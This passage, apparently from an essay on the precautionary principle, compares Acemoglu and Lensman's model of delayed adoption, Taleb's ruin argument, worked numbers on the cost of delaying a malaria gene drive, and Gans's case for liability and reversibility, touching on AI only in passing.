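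The argument supports caution without relying on how earlier technologies turned out, but it relies instead on assumptions about this one. The planner assigns a probability to the disaster and knows how large the damage could be, so she is uncertain but not severely unaware. Acemoglu and Lensman also note that subtracting damage from output, as their model does, may not suit a threat to human existence.

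She also learns about the disaster at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. This assumption greatly affects how long she waits. If waiting taught her nothing, and she ignored what she might learn from trials, the same sector would wait almost 250 years at the slower growth rate, until the new technology was more than four times as productive as the old. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use may help people learn, and suggest that this could justify experiments in a few sectors. The Hugging Face breach shows both the benefit and the risk of such experiments, since OpenAI learned something important by running the models but harmed another company in doing so.

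Their case for regulation is stronger than their case for particular adoption dates. Firms that bear only part of the damage will adopt the technology too early, and the most dangerous sectors may adopt it first if the harm there falls mainly on other people. They prove that a regulator could improve on this by letting low-damage sectors choose when to adopt while keeping the others out until a set date. She has to know which sectors could do the most harm, but she does not have to foresee the particular disaster.

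### Ruin

Taleb, a former trader who writes about rare events, and four co-authors make a more radical argument in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014). They reserve precaution for actions that could spread harm through a whole system and cause ruin, meaning a loss with no recovery. They would leave most risks, including those of nuclear power, to ordinary cost–benefit analysis because they think the harm would stay local.

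Someone who repeats a gamble can usually make up a loss in a later round, but ruin prevents any later rounds. If each exposure has a 0.1% chance of ruin, the chance of surviving is about 37% after 1,000 exposures and close to zero after 10,000. A risk that looks acceptable once may therefore be unacceptable when repeated, however large the benefit each time.

The argument works better than most under unawareness, because a person can apply it without knowing how the disaster would happen. She only has to ask whether a technology can spread and whether its effects would be permanent. A gene drive can spread, and so can an AI model whose weights anyone can copy.

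But repeated exposure makes ruin certain only if the risk does not fall quickly enough. If the chance of ruin is 1% for the first exposure and halves with each one after that, the chance of surviving all of them is about 98%. The risk might fall like this if people make a technology safer as they use it, but it might rise if they keep building more powerful versions. The argument is therefore stronger against an open-ended race than against one carefully chosen release.

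Forgoing a technology can also carry a risk of ruin. Suppose humanity faces a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and a new technology would halve that chance but carries a one-off 2% risk of causing extinction itself. Over a century, the chance of survival is about 90% without the technology and 93% with it. Adopting it improves the chance of survival over any period longer than about 40 years. The answer would change with different numbers, but a rule based only on the new technology's risk cannot determine which choice is safer.

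Taleb and his co-authors also treat ruin as an infinite loss, so that no finite benefit can justify any chance of it. This makes the rule firm, but also absolute in a way that most defenders of precaution reject. If both options carry some chance of ruin, the expected loss is infinite either way, and the decision-maker has to compare the probabilities of ruin instead. Taleb and his co-authors apply the rule to genetically modified crops, which depends heavily on the judgement that harm would spread. Many scientists think it would not, and would class these crops as a local risk.

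### The price of waiting

Critics of precaution can estimate some of the benefits it gives up. Suppose a gene drive would prevent one malaria death in ten, or about 60,000 a year. Five more years of study would lead to 300,000 preventable deaths if the drive was safe all along. If there were a 1% chance of an ecological disaster, and the study was certain to reveal it, the delay would be worthwhile only if the disaster was about as bad as 30 million deaths. At a 10% chance, the threshold would be about 2.7 million deaths. If the study might miss the danger, the disaster would have to be even worse to justify the delay.

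This is a serious argument because the deaths from delay are predictable. It does not settle the matter, since a defender of delay may fear a disaster on that scale, and the critic cannot rule one out. But the defender should have to explain what researchers are likely to learn in the extra five years. If they have already learned all they can from cage trials, people will die during the delay and researchers will learn very little.

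When a new technology raises output, delaying it loses little output at first and more as the delay continues. At Acemoglu and Lensman's faster growth rate, an economy that went without the new technology for ten years would lose about one year's worth of the old technology's output in total, before discounting. Over the next ten years, it would lose about three more years' worth. A short pause is therefore much easier to defend than one without an end date, even if the danger is the same.

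Some economists prefer to let developers proceed and make them pay for any harm. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, finds that liability after the event works better than restrictions beforehand in many scenarios. Liability doesn't block projects that would have turned out well, and it uses information that nobody has at the start.

In the mine example, liability works only for a developer who suspects the hazard and can afford the damage. Suppose he knows the true probabilities and must pay for any harm, up to a limit of *K*. His expected payoff is 7.6 − 0.1*K* without a study and 4.6 with one, so he studies only if *K* is above 30. If he would go bankrupt at 20, he goes ahead without a study, even if a leak would do 200 units of damage. A developer who has never thought of the poison skips the study however rich he is, because he does not expect to owe anything for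 it, but the burden of proof still applies to him. Liability would also deter nobody from risking a disaster that destroyed the courts, because no one could enforce it.

Making adoption easier to reverse may reduce both the danger and the delay. In a commentary on AI, Gans (2024) recommends this as a form of insurance, perhaps through reforms to institutions and infrastructure. Under Acemoglu and Lensman's condition, if the chance that a sector would be stuck after a disaster fell from 50% to 10%, the sector that should have waited about 35 years would need to wait only about 16.
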